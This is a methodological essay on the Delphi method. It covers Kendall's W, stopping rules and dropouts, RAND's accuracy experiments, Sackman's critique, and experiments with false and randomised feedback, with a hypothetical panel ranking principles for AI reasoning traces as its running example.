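Percentage rules work for one item at a time. For complete rankings, Okoli and Pawlowski follow Schmidt in using Kendall's W, which measures how similar the panellists' rankings are as a whole. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the rankings are identical. The formula is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where m is the number of panellists and n the number of items. To obtain S, the facilitator adds up the ranks each item received, subtracts the mean of these totals from each total, squares the differences and adds them up. If panellists agree, some items collect mostly low ranks and others mostly high ones, so the totals are far apart and S is large. If panellists disagree, high and low ranks cancel out and the totals are similar. The rest of the formula divides S by the largest value it could have.

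Suppose four panellists rank five principles, A to E, from 1 (most important) to 5. E is the principle that a reasoning trace should reflect how the model reached its answer. Only panellists 3 and 4 change their rankings in the second round.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist 1, both rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Panellist 2, both rounds | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Panellist 3, round 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
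| Panellist 4, round 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total, round 1** | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Panellist 3, round 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Panellist 4, round 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total, round 2** | 6 | 9 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

The mean total is 12 in both rounds. In round 1, the totals differ from it by −2, 0, −2, 0 and 4, so S = 4 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 16 = 24. With four panellists and five items, W = (12 × 24) / (16 × 120) = 0.15. In round 2, the differences are −6, −3, −2, 3 and 8. This gives S = 122 and W = 0.76.

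In Schmidt's guide to interpreting W, 0.7 indicates strong agreement, and Okoli and Pawlowski stop the rounds once W reaches that value. By that standard, the panel reached agreement in round 2 but not in round 1. W doesn't show why panellist 4 moved E from first place to last. Another panellist's rationale may have convinced them, or they may have moved it because everyone else had put it last.

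Small panels need some caution because random rankings by m panellists would give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.25 for four people but only about 0.06 for 18. The 0.15 in round 1 is below the average expected by chance, and panellists 2 and 4 gave exactly opposite rankings. In large panels, weak agreement easily becomes statistically significant, since a significant W shows only that the panel agrees more than random rankings would. With 100 panellists, five items and a W of 0.15, the usual test statistic, m(n − 1)W, is 60, far above the 9.5 or so needed for significance at the 5% level.

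#### Agreement without a change of mind

If panellist 4 drops out after round 1 and nobody else changes their ranking, the rank totals for the remaining three panellists are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 15, with a mean of 9. S is 50 and W = (12 × 50) / (9 × 120) = 0.56. The dropout alone has raised measured agreement from 0.15 to 0.56.

The final ranking is A, B, C, D, E whether two panellists change their minds or one leaves, and in both cases every remaining panellist puts E last. A reader who saw only this ranking would conclude that experts consider it unimportant whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer, even though in the dropout version the only panellist who ranked that principle first has stopped answering.

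Panels often shrink. In 83% of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, the last round had no more participants than the first, and these panels lost 19% of their members on average. Niederberger and colleagues' own panel went from 91 members to 56, a loss of 38%. Most people who leave may just be busy, but the reviewed studies usually didn't discuss why people left. Schifano and Niederberger cite other researchers who suspect, as Linstone and Turoff did, that dissenters are more likely to leave. A facilitator can check for this by recalculating the first-round results using only the panellists who finished. In the example, W for those three was already 0.56 in the first round.

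### Agreement and stability are different

A facilitator also has to decide when to stop. Two possible reasons are agreement and stability, which means that answers no longer change from one round to the next. Answers can be stable without agreement if two camps have read each other's arguments and kept their positions, while a majority that forms in one round might dissolve in the next. MacFarlane and Zierhut report that some methodologists consider stability more important and would continue until the answers settle before measuring how much the panel agrees. This would suit reasoning principles well, since lasting disagreement about a principle is a useful finding.

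Stability also needs a numerical rule. MacFarlane and Zierhut give the example of a mean rating that changes by no more than 0.2 points between rounds. Such a rule is easy to apply but can miss changes that cancel out. If one panellist's rating goes from 5 to 3 and another's from 3 to 5, the mean stays the same. Okoli and Pawlowski suggest McNemar's test for comparing mean ranks, but that test is designed for paired yes-or-no answers and seems a poor fit.

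Some studies test for both agreement and stability. *Initial validity and reliability testing of the SGBA-5* required 75% of experts to rate an item at least 4 out of 5 and a statistical test to show that the answers were stable, after at least three rounds. The study would also have stopped if the spread of the ratings relative to their mean had barely changed between rounds, which it treated as stable disagreement. A facilitator using such a rule can end a study without consensus and still report a result.

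Only 9% of the studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review used stability as a reason to stop. In 30%, the researchers stopped after a fixed number of rounds, and in 23% they stopped when the panel reached consensus, while 46% did not make the reason clear. Many facilitators, including Niederberger and colleagues, also make it impossible to check stability because they remove items from the questionnaire as soon as the panel agrees on them. An item with around 75% support then gets several chances to pass but can't lose its place once it has passed.

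Some of the change between rounds is random. Lange and colleagues surveyed their patients a second time, within two weeks and without feedback. The patients gave the same answer 88.5% of the time on the three-point scale, 75.3% on the five-point scale and 67.8% on the nine-point scale. Most of the changes on the nine-point scale were small, but a facilitator who saw a third of the answers change between rounds might easily attribute the changes to feedback.

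Continuing until the panel agrees is also risky. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, a narrative review, warns that participants in an open-ended series of rounds may become frustrated and agree just to finish. This is a problem for Okoli and Pawlowski's suggestion that willing panellists could continue until W reaches the desired level. Schifano and Niederberger recommend three rounds at most, and 90% of the studies they reviewed had two or three.

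### What to fix in advance and what to disclose

Niederberger and colleagues' panel agreed on 38 items, which make up DELPHISTAR, a reporting guideline for Delphi studies in the health and social sciences. A study of reasoning principles could use it with few changes. A related guideline, ACCORD, covers all consensus methods in biomedicine.

Authors who follow DELPHISTAR state how they defined and measured consensus, an item that 95% of the panel supported. They report why they stopped, how many experts were invited and took part in each round, what feedback panellists received, and the results of every round. They also explain how they dealt with dissent and unclear results, and where they departed from their plan. With this information, a reader could at least notice that the fourth panellist in the example was missing.

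Several items that would help readers judge a ranking failed to reach 75%, including how a study handles refusals and dropouts (73%), the competence of the experts (73%) and the availability of the dataset (61%). Panellists pointed out that competence is hard to define and measure. Omitting the dataset is serious for a ranking of reasoning principles, because readers need each panellist's anonymous answers, not just medians and percentages, to apply a different consensus rule or recalculate W without the dropouts.

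Researchers can report a consensus rule in full, as DELPHISTAR recommends, and still have chosen it after looking at the ratings. MacFarlane and Zierhut therefore advise researchers to settle the conditions for ending the study, including any criteria for stability, before they collect data. Grant and colleagues want researchers to go further and preregister their analysis plans by depositing them in a public database, where others can compare them with the published analysis.

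Some recent studies do much of this. The protocol *Consensus on recommended evaluation tools in multiple sclerosis (CORE-MS)* sets a threshold of 75% in advance. If the study doesn't reach it, the researchers plan to report each round, look into the reasons and discuss the implications. *Identifying and measuring important outcomes for evaluating the impact of pharmacist prescribing* follows DELPHISTAR, and its protocol set a limit of three rounds. But *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology*, a review of studies in ear, nose and throat medicine, found a study protocol in only 19 articles, though 63 provided information about the project's background.

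For a ranking of reasoning principles, the plan would have to specify the scale and which of its points count as agreement, the threshold for consensus, the rule for dropping items, the maximum number of rounds, and how to treat people who miss a round. The rule for dropping items needs particular care because removing one principle can change the order of the rest. The plan should also specify whether panellists will know the threshold. Niederberger and colleagues told theirs, which is transparent, but a panellist who knows that a principle has 73% agreement and needs 75% can also see how much a tactical vote would help.

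## Does repeated feedback make a group more accurate?

Panellists usually agree more after a round of feedback. Researchers can test whether the group is also more accurate only on questions whose answers they can check. On these questions, feedback usually improves the median a little. Giving panellists a relevant fact or applying a simple statistical correction has improved it much more.

### Why the median might move toward the truth

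Dalkey explained the improvement by dividing panellists into holdouts, who keep their first answer after seeing the group's, and swingers, who change it. If the holdouts know more and the swingers move toward the middle of the group, the average shifts toward the better-informed answers.

Suppose five panellists estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. They answer 20, 40, 60, 90 and 100, so the median is 60 and the mean is 62. The panellists who said 90 and 100 know the subject and keep their answers. Those who said 20 and 40 see the median and change theirs to 60. The mean rises to 74, which is closer to the truth, although nobody has learned anything about the question.

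But the median is still 60. As Dalkey pointed out, it changes only if somebody crosses it. Convergence alone therefore doesn't improve it. If everyone moved exactly to the median, the panel would agree perfectly, but its answer would be no better than before. If the panellist who said 40 reconsiders and goes up to 80, the median becomes 80.

The theory also holds only if the panelists who are reluctant to change their answers tend to be the ones who know more. People can also hold out because they are stubborn or wrongly confident. If the true value in the example is 20, the holdouts are the worst-informed members of the panel, and the same movement takes the mean from 62 to 74, further from the truth.

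In Dalkey's data, the holdouts' first answers tended to be more accurate than the swingers', but this is weaker support than it seems. The chance that a panellist would change an answer rose almost in proportion to the answer's distance from the median, so many holdouts were simply people who were already near the median. They may have stayed there because the feedback gave them no reason to move. Better evidence comes from panellists who were equally far from the median, among whom those further from the truth tended to move more. Dalkey compared this to two forces, one pulling answers toward the median and the other toward the true answer, and found the pull toward the median much stronger.

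### RAND's experiments with students

Dalkey's team ran its experiments in 1968 with paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The experiments used about 300 general-knowledge questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to make an informed guess. Each group had 11 to 30 members and normally answered 20 questions. Between rounds, the researchers showed the group the median of its answers and the range containing the middle half of them.

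Two further tests checked whether thinking again was enough to improve accuracy. One group answered the questions again after 24 hours and another after half an hour, both without feedback. The table shows how the medians changed between the first and second rounds. Its last row comes from a later experiment with predictions.

| What the students saw before round 2 | Closer to the truth | Unchanged | Further away |
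|---|---|---|---|
| Median and quartiles, 11 groups | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| Nothing, 24 hours later | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Nothing, half an hour later | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Group feedback, predictions | 45 | 69 | 14 |

With feedback, 64% of the medians that changed became more accurate and the rest became less accurate. None of the 11 groups had more medians get worse than better. This overall improvement is unlikely to be luck. But Dalkey noted that when a group's first answer was already very accurate, any change was likely to make it less accurate.

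When the two groups answered again without feedback, 13 medians became more accurate and 16 became less accurate, so rethinking alone doesn't explain the gain. The researchers then showed each group its medians and quartiles. One group improved nine answers and worsened five, while the other improved six and worsened six. Each group answered only 20 questions, which is too few to determine how much the feedback contributed.

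Dalkey also compared feedback with discussion. Two groups of five graduate students each answered 20 questions, half by anonymous questionnaire and half in a meeting. The questionnaire gave the more accurate answer to 13 questions and the meeting to seven, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another experiment, 23 students received feedback and then discussed the questions in groups of two or three. Feedback improved eight median answers and worsened four, and the discussion then improved nine and worsened eight.

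#### The answers converged more than they improved

In the first round, the median answer tended to have a larger error on questions where the students disagreed more, so the spread of the answers was a useful guide to their accuracy. Feedback made the spread a less useful guide because it reduced the spread much more than the error. Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much.

If a panel's answers fall within a narrow range before its members have seen one another's answers, a facilitator can treat that agreement as some evidence that they are right. Agreement that appears only after feedback is much weaker evidence.

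### Facts helped, but percentiles and reasons didn't

Dalkey hoped that students would be less drawn to the median if they couldn't see it. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) tested this in *The Delphi Method, IV* by telling each student only the percentile of their own answer within the group. A student at the 90th percentile would learn that their answer was high for the group but would have no number to copy. This feedback worked no better than showing the median and quartiles.

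The same researchers gave other students a relevant fact along with the median and quartiles. These students changed more of their answers, and their accuracy improved significantly. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, give the size of the effect. They measured a group's error as

E = |ln(median / true answer)|,

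which is 0 for a correct median and 0.69 for one that is half or twice the true answer. With the added fact, the average error fell from 1.28 to 0.81. In the control groups, which received only the usual feedback, it fell from 1.20 to 1.14. A typical median thus went from being wrong by a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 2.2 with the fact, but only from 3.3 to 3.1 without it.

Dalkey also tested whether exchanging reasons improves accuracy. Students whose second answers lay outside the previous round's interquartile range had to explain them, and the researchers summarised the explanations for the whole group. The group's answers became no more accurate than those of a control group that saw only numbers. This result may not apply to experts, because a student's reasons for a guess about African telephones probably contain little that the others don't know, whereas an expert's reasons may include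 a fact that is new to the rest of the panel. Dalkey suspected that more opinions help panellists little but that hard information might help more, and the 1970 experiment confirmed this.

A facilitator can also improve the group's answer without consulting the panel again. *Group Judgment Technology*, a later summary of the research programme that Dalkey led, reports that people tend to underestimate uncertain numbers. Using the 63rd percentile of the answers as the group's estimate, instead of the median, reduced the average error by about 30%, though this correction works only where people regularly guess too low. A round of feedback reduced the average error by only 4% to 5% in the control groups that Dalkey and Brown compared.

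### From known facts to predictions

One weakness of testing Delphi with almanac questions is that somebody already knows the answers. So in May 1969, Dalkey and Brown asked 151 students to predict economic, political and population figures up to about six months ahead. The students made 40 predictions in eight groups, and the researchers later found usable answers for 32 of them.

The group medians changed less often than with almanac questions, but 76% of the changes were improvements, compared with 60% in an earlier almanac series. The students' answers again converged too much. On 29 of the 32 questions, the error grew relative to the spread of answers, typically by a factor of 1.8.

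These predictions also support the theory of holdouts and swingers better than the almanac questions do. Dalkey and Brown grouped the medians that changed according to whether they had started too high or too low.

| First median | Almanac: better | Almanac: worse | Predictions: better | Predictions: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 78 | 32 | 31 | 10 |
| Too high | 10 | 28 | 14 | 4 |

On the almanac questions, 71% of the medians that were too low improved, but 74% of those that were too high got worse. Leaving aside medians that overshot the true answer, more than 70% in both groups moved upward. Most medians had started too low, so a general upward drift could explain the improvement even if the better-informed students had no special influence.

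The predictions show no such drift. The groups improved 76% of the medians that were too low and 78% of those that were too high, as we would expect if the changes came from knowledge. Dalkey and Brown had no explanation for the difference. The almanac results, which people cite most often in favour of Delphi, may therefore owe a good deal to the choice of questions.

### How Delphi compares with other methods

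Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999) is the most useful overview of such tests. It reviews the experimental literature and compares Delphi with ordinary discussion groups and with statistical groups, in which members answer separately and the researcher simply combines their answers.

| Compared with | Delphi better | Tie | Delphi worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
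| Discussion groups | 5 studies | 2 | 1 |

Delphi did better than combining separate answers by 12 studies to 2. If the two methods were equally accurate, 14 independent studies would split at least that unevenly only about 1% of the time. The evidence that Delphi does better than ordinary discussion is weaker, because a split of 5 to 1 or more uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. Neither tally measures how much better Delphi was, and both give a small experiment the same weight as a large one.

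Rowe and Wright found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured methods, such as the nominal group technique, in which people write down their ideas in silence, present them in turn and then discuss them. Some of Delphi's benefit may therefore come from having an orderly procedure of any kind.

Rowe and Wright also warned against generalising from laboratory studies. Experimenters often failed to control important conditions, such as how much panellists differed in expertise and what kind of feedback they received. The theory of holdouts and swingers depends on these conditions. If all the panellists are students who know equally little, there are no well-informed holdouts for the swingers to move toward. Rowe and Wright therefore thought that a well-designed Delphi with real experts might do better than the laboratory versions. This is a plausible prediction rather than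 a finding. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, notes that validation studies are few and often leave out the relevant conditions.

Results vary between studies. In *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*, Boje and Murnighan (1978) gave 324 students four problems, including how many dollar bills weigh a pound (490). Each student in the Delphi groups received the others' estimates and reasons word for word. After three rounds, these groups were no more accurate than the averages of students who had reconsidered the problems alone. Both the Delphi groups and the nominal groups became more confident. Four problems are too few to show that feedback is useless, but the experiment did include the exchange of reasons that many facilitators rely on.

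*The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) reviewed further comparisons, with mixed results. In one, Delphi was more accurate than both a committee and a plain questionnaire. In another, meetings consistently did better, though not significantly. In a third, which measured the quality of solutions to a technical problem, Delphi came last of three methods. Some of the negative results are also weak evidence. In one much-cited experiment, the Delphi participants exchanged written feedback while sitting in the same room, which defeats much of the method's purpose.

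*Group-based judgmental forecasting*, a later review by Wright and Rowe, examines when panellists are right to change their minds. The conditions include having group members who differ from one another and a procedure that protects minority opinion. A panel whose members share the same training and assumptions would gain less from repeated rounds.

Checkable results from outside the laboratory are scarce and mixed. *Incorporating Judgments in Sales Forecasts* describes how American Hoist & Derrick, a machinery company, used Delphi to forecast its 1975 sales. The forecast was off by less than 1%, compared with significantly larger errors in the previous ten years, but it covered a single year and had no control group. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports on a follow-up with contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast. Their predictions had proved too optimistic, and many of them had become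 thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### Sackman's critique and the replies

Sackman wanted Delphi studies to meet the standards that psychologists set for tests and questionnaires. He objected that in a typical study, the facilitator picks experts without checking that they can predict anything, and asks them about something as loosely defined as future quality of life. The facilitator then shows them the majority view and reports the narrower range of answers that follows as an expert consensus, although no one has checked any answer against real outcomes.

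Sackman gave evidence for several of these steps. On the value of expertise, he cited eight forecasts of US national product for 1953 to 1963. The experts were wrong by an average of $10 billion, while assuming that the previous year's growth would continue gave an average error of $12 billion. OBrien later found that all but one of the studies comparing experts with laypeople reported little difference in the quality or accuracy of their answers. In one Delphi on communication services in the home, 26 experts and 25 housewives gave very similar forecasts.

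A colleague had read about a badly chosen panel in *The New Yorker*. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little was using Delphi to advise the US government on a safe limit for asbestos fibres in workplace air. Its health panel could have agreed perfectly and still produced a worthless result, because only one member, Dr Selikoff, had never taken consulting fees or research money from the asbestos industry. Selikoff asked why anyone should guess at the effects when studies of deaths among asbestos workers had already shown them.

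Sackman also argued that panellists' judgements are independent only in the first round, so their agreement after seeing the group's answer no longer counts as separate confirmations. Agreement between separate panels may also be less impressive than it sounds. When two panels forecast the dates of the same 55 events, the differences between their medians had a standard deviation of about three and a half years. A supporter of Delphi called this highly consistent. Sackman replied that it implied a margin of seven years either way, which is large for events the panels expected within about 20 years.

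In 1975, the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted a whole issue to replies to Sackman's critique. According to OBrien, Helmer, one of Delphi's inventors, called it a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception. Helmer admitted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified and that the method needed more research, but he maintained that experiments showed it to be slightly better than the alternatives. Another defender, Twiss, thought Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but could not be dismissed entirely, partly because RAND itself had published them.

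Sackman went further than his evidence. He wanted organisations to replace conventional Delphi with "demonstrably superior" questionnaire techniques, but said he had not compared it systematically with competing methods. He also conceded that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results are unreliable. Some of his examples show flaws in a particular study rather than in repeated feedback. A panel of asbestos consultants, for instance, would have been just as biased in a single survey or a meeting. In Rowe and Wright's tally 25 years later, Delphi did better overall than simply combining separate answers.

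His objection to treating agreement as truth still holds, and RAND's own data support it, since the students' answers converged far more than they improved. His objection to generalising from almanac questions to distant forecasts also holds. Dalkey and Brown extended the evidence only to forecasts about six months ahead, which is little help with a prediction for 20 years ahead. His demand that facilitators show why their panellists count as experts is also hard to dispute, because the theory of improvement depends on some panellists knowing more than others.

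### What the accuracy tests never asked

None of these accuracy tests included a question like "How important is this principle?", which has no correct answer to score a group against. For the RAND study *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, Dalkey and Rourke (1971) instead had two groups of students list and rate the values they considered important to higher education and the quality of life. The two groups' ratings correlated highly, and the students converged about as much as they did on factual questions. Dalkey and Rourke concluded that Delphi suits value judgements as well as facts.

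Their results show that students can perform the task and that similar groups rate values similarly, but not that the second-round ratings were better than the first. Two groups from the same university may overlook the same things, and the almanac experiments had already shown that groups also converge when their answers are becoming less accurate.

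## Do panellists move toward the group answer even when it is wrong?

Many panellists move toward a wrong group answer, at least for a round. RAND's experiments couldn't show this clearly, because a group's median usually carried some information, and students who moved toward it might have been using that information sensibly. In a false-feedback experiment, the facilitator removes this ambiguity by showing panellists an invented group answer, so anyone who moves toward it can't be drawing on what the group knows.

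Researchers ran at least five such experiments between about 1970 and 2005, and in all of them panellists moved toward the invented answer. Three of the five were student theses, which are less likely than journal articles to be selected for striking results. It is less clear how far panellists move and whether they stay there.

### Experiments with invented feedback

Cyphert and Gant ran one of the earliest tests using false feedback, as part of a Delphi on teacher education. Their panel rated one statement below average, then rated it above average after seeing false feedback about it (recounted in Hsu and Sandford, 2007, *The Delphi Technique*). Cyphert and Gant concluded that a facilitator could use the method to shape opinion as well as collect it. The shift was large, but it concerned a single statement.

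Hsu and Sandford also cite a longer experiment by Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975). Over four rounds, 21 members of a transport planning class rated the importance of nine goals for a new transport link on a nine-point scale. After the first round, the researchers altered the feedback for one goal, keeping construction and operating costs low, by showing the panel a distribution of ratings with a much lower mean than the real one. They chose this goal because the panel seemed to agree on it.

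After receiving false feedback on one goal, several panellists lowered their ratings of it in the second round. The researchers then returned to genuine feedback, and the third-round ratings were much like those in the first, with a mean of about 5.9 compared with 6.1. Scheibe and colleagues saw the difference as a lasting effect of the false feedback, but it could easily be ordinary drift, since the mean for another goal, with genuine feedback throughout, changed by 0.9.

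They suggested that the ratings recovered because panellists wanted to be near the group, and went back to their first ratings once the group seemed to be doing the same. If so, many panellists had never changed their minds about costs. But they may instead have treated the false ratings as evidence of what their colleagues thought, and dropped it when better evidence arrived. With only one goal and 21 people, the study can't show which explanation is right.

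OBrien reviewed both experiments and a third, and reported that in all three the mean moved toward the false feedback.

#### A design with a comparison group

In 1977, a doctoral researcher at Portland State University gave two groups of 30 US Air Force officers the same 30 factual statements. One group saw falsified statistics for 15 of the statements and the other saw them for the remaining 15. For each statement, the group that didn't see false statistics served as a control, so the effect of the falsification could be separated from changes that would have happened anyway.

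The researcher largely succeeded in moving the answers to a chosen value, and additional rounds strengthened the effect. The manipulation also worked in a similar study that asked other officers about values instead of facts. Of these experiments, that study is the closest to a ranking of reasoning principles, because rating importance is also a value judgement. The false statistics also significantly affected how far the answers converged and how stable they were. Convergence and stability are the usual reasons for ending a Delphi study, so the decision to stop can depend on what the facilitator chose to display.

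This design also allows a simple measure of how strongly a displayed figure attracts people. If the two groups start with similar answers, the share of the distance that panellists travel toward the figure is

w = (A − B) / (F − G),

where F is the false figure, G is the genuine one, and A and B are the second-round means of the groups that saw them. Suppose one group sees a genuine mean rating of 5 and the other an invented mean of 8, and their second-round means are 5.0 and 6.2. Then w = 1.2 / 3 = 0.4, so the invented figure pulled the ratings 40% of the way.

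The same pull would operate in a study that showed panellists the real mean. If every panellist moves 40% of the way to that mean in each round, the standard deviation shrinks to 60% of its previous value. A standard deviation of 2.0 falls to 1.2 after one round of feedback and to 0.72 after two. The panel would look much more united, although the mean hadn't moved and nobody had given anyone a reason to change their answer.

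#### When panellists could have worked out the answer

Panellists can move toward a wrong group answer even when they know the subject well. *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique* (Tolon, 2005) tested this with an online panel of people who had a background in mathematics. They estimated the areas of irregular shapes, a task for which they had more than enough training, and were shown a deceptive figure in place of the group's answer. Most tended to move toward that figure, and more so as the rounds went on. Tolon concluded that knowing the subject well isn't enough to make someone a good panellist.

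For the most part, Tolon's panellists also became more confident over the rounds, but the Air Force officers became less confident overall when they saw manipulated statistics. A facilitator therefore can't rely on panellists' stated confidence as a warning that the feedback has misled them.

#### What false feedback can't show

Moving toward a false answer can be rational. The panellists didn't know that the figures were invented, and learning that 20 competent colleagues disagree is a reason to reconsider. This defence is weaker in Tolon's experiment, because the panellists could check the shape in front of them. It is also weaker for ratings of importance. A panellist who rated "the response considers all relevant viewpoints" 4 and sees a median of 8 learns that others value the principle more, but not why.

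The experiments also can't separate anchoring from majority pressure, since an invented median can cause either. To isolate anchoring, they would have needed a condition in which panellists saw a number they knew was unrelated to their colleagues' answers.

Facilitators influence panels even when they report the group's answers honestly. Hsu and Sandford quote Dalkey and Helmer's admission that some "leading" by the experimenters was inevitable, because they selected the information the experts received. A facilitator who summarises 30 comments in three sentences also has to choose what the panellists see.

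### Why ratings change in ordinary panels

When the feedback is genuine, panellists move less uniformly than the experiments might suggest. In 2020, Khodyakov and colleagues examined 1,846 pairs of answers that 55 participants gave before and after feedback. The answer moved toward the group median in 28% of the pairs and did not move toward or away from it in 53%. In the other 19%, it moved away from the median, which a pull toward the majority can't explain.

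We can't assume that feedback causes all of the movement toward the group answer, because panellists' ratings vary a little even without it. A panellist who gives an unusually low rating may hold an unusual view, or may have misread the question or been in a bad mood. On a second try, such accidents will probably have less effect, and the rating will be closer to the middle. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects extreme ratings most.

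In an experiment reported in Linstone and Turoff's 1975 collection, a class of 98 graduate students, mostly schoolteachers, answered several kinds of questions, including what certain American values ought to be. The researchers used a personality test to identify the most and least dogmatic students. On the values questions, students in these two groups changed 59% to 72% of their answers after feedback if the answers lay outside the interquartile range, but only 13% to 16% if they lay inside it. The difference suggests strong pressure on outliers, even on questions where each person is entitled to their own opinion, though some of it would have appeared without feedback because unusual answers are more likely to contain mistakes.

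Because of regression to the mean, some extreme ratings move inward in the second round even if feedback has no effect. Random errors also push some moderate ratings outward, so if the errors are as large in the second round as in the first, the overall spread stays about the same. A count of outliers that moved inward is therefore weak evidence that feedback had an effect. A clear fall in the standard deviation is better evidence that something more than chance was involved, but it doesn't identify the cause.

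#### What panellists say about their reasons

Fish and colleagues (2020) examined the reasons participants gave for changing their ratings. Of 2,298 stated reasons, 23% were that the participant had had time to reflect and 21% were that the participant had come to see the question as others might, neither of which amounts to giving in to a majority.

Participants who cited "time to reflect" might have changed their ratings without any feedback. Those who cited seeing the question as others might are harder to classify. A researcher who works on mathematical proofs might rate faithfulness low, then raise the rating after thinking of an auditor who has to rely on a model's reasoning trace. That would be a good reason to change. But a participant could give the same explanation after noticing that most people disagreed and deciding to go along. People don't always know why they changed their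 minds, and few like to report that they conformed. The percentages are therefore better evidence that reflection and perspective-taking occur than that conformity is rare.

Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer found some signs of uncomfortable conformity in a questionnaire after their last round. Panellists whose third-round ratings were closer to the most common one tended to be less satisfied with the results and to report more trouble exchanging ideas through the feedback. The researchers speculated that anonymity may even have encouraged people to give in on paper while keeping their original views. They partly blamed the speed of the rounds, which led panellists to write few comments and left mostly histograms as feedback. With 21 people and many possible correlations to test, these findings are only suggestive. They do point to a risk that people who agreed only on paper may object when someone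 acts on the result, which the final statistics wouldn't show.

#### Recruiting people who are willing to move

Some of the convergence can come from how panellists are chosen. Hsu and Sandford repeat the advice that a suitable panellist should be willing to revise earlier judgements "for the purpose of reaching or attaining consensus". It is reasonable to require panellists to listen to arguments, but a panel selected for its willingness to revise for the sake of consensus would probably converge regardless of the merits of the question.

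Hsu and Sandford also describe a third round in which panellists either revise their ratings or explain why they remain outside the consensus. This repeats a problem with RAND's early procedure, because disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. They suggest at one point that statistical summaries leave panellists with no real or perceived pressure to conform, but later list subtle pressure to conform with the group's ratings among the method's main drawbacks. The false-feedback experiments support the later statement. O'Brien also cites evidence that questionnaires may not eliminate group pressure, and lists the need to be included among the personality traits that affect how a Delphi works.

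### Randomised trials of feedback

Randomised trials do not rely on people's explanations. Researchers randomly assign panellists to different kinds of feedback and compare the results, so any systematic difference must come from the feedback. Several of these trials were part of studies developing core sets, which are minimum lists of what every study or registry in a field should record. Choosing such a list resembles choosing reasoning principles, because panellists rate many worthwhile items and there is no answer key.

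#### Own group or all groups

Brookes and colleagues (2016) ran three trials in which patients and health professionals rated items from 1 to 9. In the second round, half of the participants saw only their own group's ratings, while the others saw both groups' ratings, displayed separately.

The type of feedback made no difference to how many ratings people changed or how much they changed them. If showing more of the panel's opinions simply increased the pressure to change, we would expect participants who saw both groups' opinions to change their ratings more.

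Some of the items kept depended on whether panellists saw ratings from both patients and professionals or only from their own group. Between 3% and 22% of items, depending on the trial, were kept under one kind of feedback but not the other. Agreement between patients and professionals on what to keep was 74% to 94% among those who saw both groups' ratings, compared with 65% to 82% among those who saw only their own group's. The spread of ratings fell under both kinds of feedback, but it fell further among people who saw both groups' ratings.

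These results are consistent with each other if people changed their ratings about as often in both conditions but moved toward different ratings. In a study of reasoning principles, a facilitator can therefore influence how far academics and company researchers appear to agree by deciding whether each group sees the other's ratings. The trials don't show which final list was better. Professionals may have learned from the patients' ratings that they had overlooked something, or may only have moved toward the figures they saw.

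#### Drawing attention to the top five

*Optimising the Delphi survey method during core set development* describes a trial from June 2026 that tested whether a more pointed summary would have a stronger effect. The trial was part of the development of a core data set for a registry. In the second round, everyone saw the median first-round score for each item, and a randomly chosen group also received instructions that included a summary of the five highest-scoring items.

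The additional summary made little difference to the percentage of respondents who gave those five items high priority. This suggests that highlighting the leading items does little to draw more support to them, or to help panellists set priorities. Repeating the questionnaire with feedback made the list of priorities longer in both groups, with more items in the second round than in the first rated 7, 8 or 9 by at least 70% of participants. Panels on reporting guidelines similarly tend to approve nearly everything.

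The trial's design limits what we can conclude from the null result. Everyone saw the medians, so the trial tested the effect of adding a top five to ordinary feedback, not the effect of feedback itself. The five highest-rated items also had less room to rise than the others, so highlighting five items from the middle of the list might have had a larger effect.

#### Mixed results and a missing comparison

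Meijering and Tobi (2016) also tested different kinds of feedback in a real Delphi and described their results as mixed. The results of these trials as a whole are mixed too. Small changes to honest feedback don't reliably affect how much panellists change their answers, although they can affect which items pass.

This doesn't contradict the false-feedback experiments, because those changed the answer that panellists believed the group gave, while the trials changed how much of the group's real answer they saw, or how prominently they saw it. If the real answers of two groups are similar, showing panellists one or both can't make much difference, however strongly people follow the majority.

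Neither Brookes and colleagues nor the 2026 trial included a group that rated twice without seeing any feedback in between. Their results therefore show how two kinds of feedback differ, but not how much of the change either kind caused. The experiments by Boje and Murnighan and by RAND did include such groups, but they tested accuracy. A trial on reasoning principles would need the same kind of group to find out how ratings of importance change without feedback.

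### Four causes of a narrower spread

Ratings can converge because panellists learn from each other's reasons, change their minds as they would have done without feedback, follow the majority, or leave the study. More than one of these can happen in the same panel, and researchers cannot tell which did from the final standard deviation.

Facilitators hope that panellists change their answers because they have learned something. A panellist who explains that a model can give a correct answer with a misleading reasoning trace may convince colleagues who hadn't thought of it. Dalkey and colleagues suggested that the relevant fact that helped RAND's students also made them more motivated to revise their answers. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, call a change of opinion "virtuous" if it improves the group's judgement. Researchers can check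 this on factual questions. For ratings of importance, the nearest substitute is to check whether panellists who changed their ratings can name the argument that persuaded them. Learning doesn't always produce agreement, because a good argument from the minority can split a panel that started out united.

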